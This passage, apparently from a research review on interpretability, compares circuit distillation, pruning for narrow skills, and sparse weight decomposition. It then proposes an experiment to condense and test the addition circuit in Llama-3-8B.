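Random pairing left the student worse than before training, which shows that imitating the wrong heads is harmful. To measure how much the right pairing helps, the fairer comparisons are the scores of 0.77 with no similarity loss and 0.79 with whole layers. Against these, the gain from matching heads is real but modest. On questions about what characters in a story believe, the student scored only 0.65, compared with the teacher's 0.76.

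Wadhwa and colleagues also checked whether the smaller student had acquired the teacher's mechanism. They compared the importance of each student head with that of its partner in the teacher, and found that much of the causal structure had carried over, but far from all of it. The rank correlation between the two rose from 0.18 to 0.55, compared with 0.27 after training on answers alone.

The similarity score also can't distinguish features that lie along the axes from the rotated ones in the opening example, because rotating a head's output leaves every inner product unchanged. A student could therefore match its teacher perfectly on this score and be just as hard to read one unit at a time, or harder. The experiments match only attention heads, but an addition circuit would also need some way of matching MLP neurons.

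### Skills that pruning cannot separate

In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) asked when one can extract a single skill from a general network. Their clearest experiment used parity, which is whether a set of bits has an odd or even number of ones. Computing parity is addition modulo 2, so it is closer to arithmetic than the tasks above.

Researchers trained small networks on two families of parity problems, then removed the neurons that mattered least for the family they wanted to keep. They removed as many as they could while brief retraining still restored that skill. Brief retraining could often partly restore the unwanted skill too, although it was too short to teach that skill from scratch. Some of the machinery for both skills must therefore have survived in the same neurons. How entangled the skills were depended heavily on the random starting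 weights, and in some runs they separated cleanly, so the entanglement in these networks was at least partly an accident of training.

Michaud and colleagues then trained the networks further on the wanted skill, with a penalty that pushes all the weights of a neuron towards zero together:

$$R = \sum_{g} \sqrt{\sum_{i \in g} \theta_i^2}$$

Here g is a neuron and the $\theta_i$ are its weights. In the network they show in most detail, they could then prune more neurons, and retraining no longer restored the other skill at any level of pruning. The mechanism was cleaner, but the penalty had created a separation that the original network lacked. Someone who examined only the final network would have wrongly concluded that the skills had always been independent.

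Pruning can preserve a skill well enough for practical use even when the skill is hard to separate cleanly. For recognising even digits in images, pruning a large network produced smaller accurate networks than distillation did, and used less data. For predicting Python code, pruning and retraining Llama-3.2-1B took less data to reach a given size and loss than distilling Llama-3.1-8B into a new network. The pruned models had an advantage because they kept trained weights, while the distilled models started from random ones. Wadhwa and colleagues' student models had already learned language, so the two studies don't conflict.

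After enough retraining, removing random parts of Llama-3.2-1B worked about as well as removing the parts that seemed least important for Python. The surviving neurons were therefore not "the Python circuit" in any strong sense, which makes pruned models less useful as explanations. The choice of what to remove mattered more in Senthil Kumar's experiments, where closing edges in random order gave circuits about 50 times larger. A likely reason is that retraining can compensate for a poor choice when much of the network remains, but not when only a few edges do.

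### Rewriting a weight matrix approximately

Sparse Weight Decomposition leaves out the search for a smaller network and splits the existing weight matrices into simpler pieces. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, approximate a matrix W as the product of two matrices, A and B, that consist mostly of zeros:

$$hW \approx hAB = \sum_i (h \cdot A_i)\, B_i$$

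where h is the input, $A_i$ is a column of A and $B_i$ a row of B. Each term is a unit that reads a few input coordinates, computes one number and writes it to a few output coordinates. Researchers can rank and ablate these units as they would neurons.

This only rewrites the model if AB equals W exactly; otherwise it alters the model. An exact rewriting is always possible, but the two that Yan and colleagues tried had dense factors, and the resulting circuits needed more connections. The sparse version is an approximation fitted to preserve the layer's output on ordinary text. For one GPT-2 matrix, an AB with a quarter as many nonzero entries differed from the original by about 42% of the original's overall magnitude, although the model's predictions got only modestly worse.

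The change is larger when the method replaces a whole model. When Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small, the errors accumulated and the loss was 3.90. Retraining the nonzero entries to predict text lowered the loss to 3.44. Because this retraining did not aim to match GPT-2's outputs, the result is better described as a new sparse model that started from GPT-2. It performed about as well as a weight-sparse model trained from scratch, using less than 1% as much training text.

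On four tasks, circuits made of these units used fewer connections than circuits made of transcoder features when each method replaced a single matrix. But Yan and colleagues measured each circuit's performance relative to its own replacement, not the original model. They matched the replacements by average prediction error, so a replacement could still disagree with the original model on a particular prompt.

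They also concede that the units are not unique. Suppose that, of the two rotated features, feature A writes to one output coordinate and feature B to another. One can split the matrix into a unit for each feature, each reading two neurons and writing to one output, or a unit for each neuron, each reading one neuron and writing to two outputs. Both splits use six nonzero numbers, so sparsity is no reason to prefer the one that separates the features.

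### How close the tests come to addition

None of these studies tested its method on ordinary sums.

| Method | Effect on the original model | Closest test to addition |
|---|---|---|
| Condensation | An adapter changes it | None of the four tasks |
| Circuit distillation | Transfers a mechanism to a student | None, though one teacher had extra training on arithmetic |
| Pruning for narrow skills | Removes parts and retrains the rest | Parity of a set of bits |
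| Sparse Weight Decomposition | Replaces matrices with approximations | Choosing a later year |

Senthil Kumar used school maths problems only to check that the adapted model still predicted such text well. Wadhwa and colleagues gave their teacher model extra training on arithmetic because earlier work had found that such training helps models keep track of objects. Draye and colleagues tested their attention penalty on addition, but in small transformers trained from scratch. In *Constructive Circuit Amplification*, which Senthil Kumar cites, Prakash and colleagues (2026) update a selected part of a model to improve its mathematical reasoning rather than to shrink its circuit.

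### Condensing an addition circuit

The missing experiment would condense the addition circuit of a pretrained model and test the result against the original. Llama-3-8B is a natural choice because researchers have already measured its heuristic neurons and digit groups. The nodes should include single neurons in the later MLP layers, since treating each layer as one node would hide the polysemanticity in question.

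The training set should include sums with carries but leave out every sum that has certain numbers, such as 37 or 62, as an operand. Senthil Kumar's adapter for Llama-3.2-1B had 11 million weights, and there are only 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, so an adapter could memorise them all. If the condensed circuit can't add 37 to other numbers, as the original model can, it has memorised the training sums instead of preserving the original mechanism.

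The digit-swap test would then show whether the condensed circuit is a faithful explanation of the original model or just a cleaner mechanism. In the original Llama-3-8B, swapping the units group gives the intended answer for 51% of pairs of sums without carries. If the same swap worked 95% of the time after condensation, the new circuit would be more modular than the original, as seems to have happened with indirect objects. If it worked about half the time and failed with the same wrong answers, the circuit would be a much better description of the original. Researchers could also ablate in the original model the neurons that condensation kept, which should destroy the model's ability to add.

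One could train the adapter to give a wrong answer, for example the sum plus 7, and see whether that circuit shrinks as far. This would be a control like Drori's nonsense task. Randomly initialised models are another useful control. *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026) found that circuits pruned from random speech models performed above chance, though usually about 10 percentage points below circuits from trained ones. Good performance after pruning is therefore only partial evidence of what a model had learned.

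A distillation experiment could test the digit groups more directly. Researchers could train one small Llama student to match the teacher's units, tens and hundreds groups, and another to match random groups of the same neurons. If the first student did better on carries and unseen numbers, this would suggest that the teacher uses the digit groups to do arithmetic, and that they are not just a convenient way to sort its neurons.
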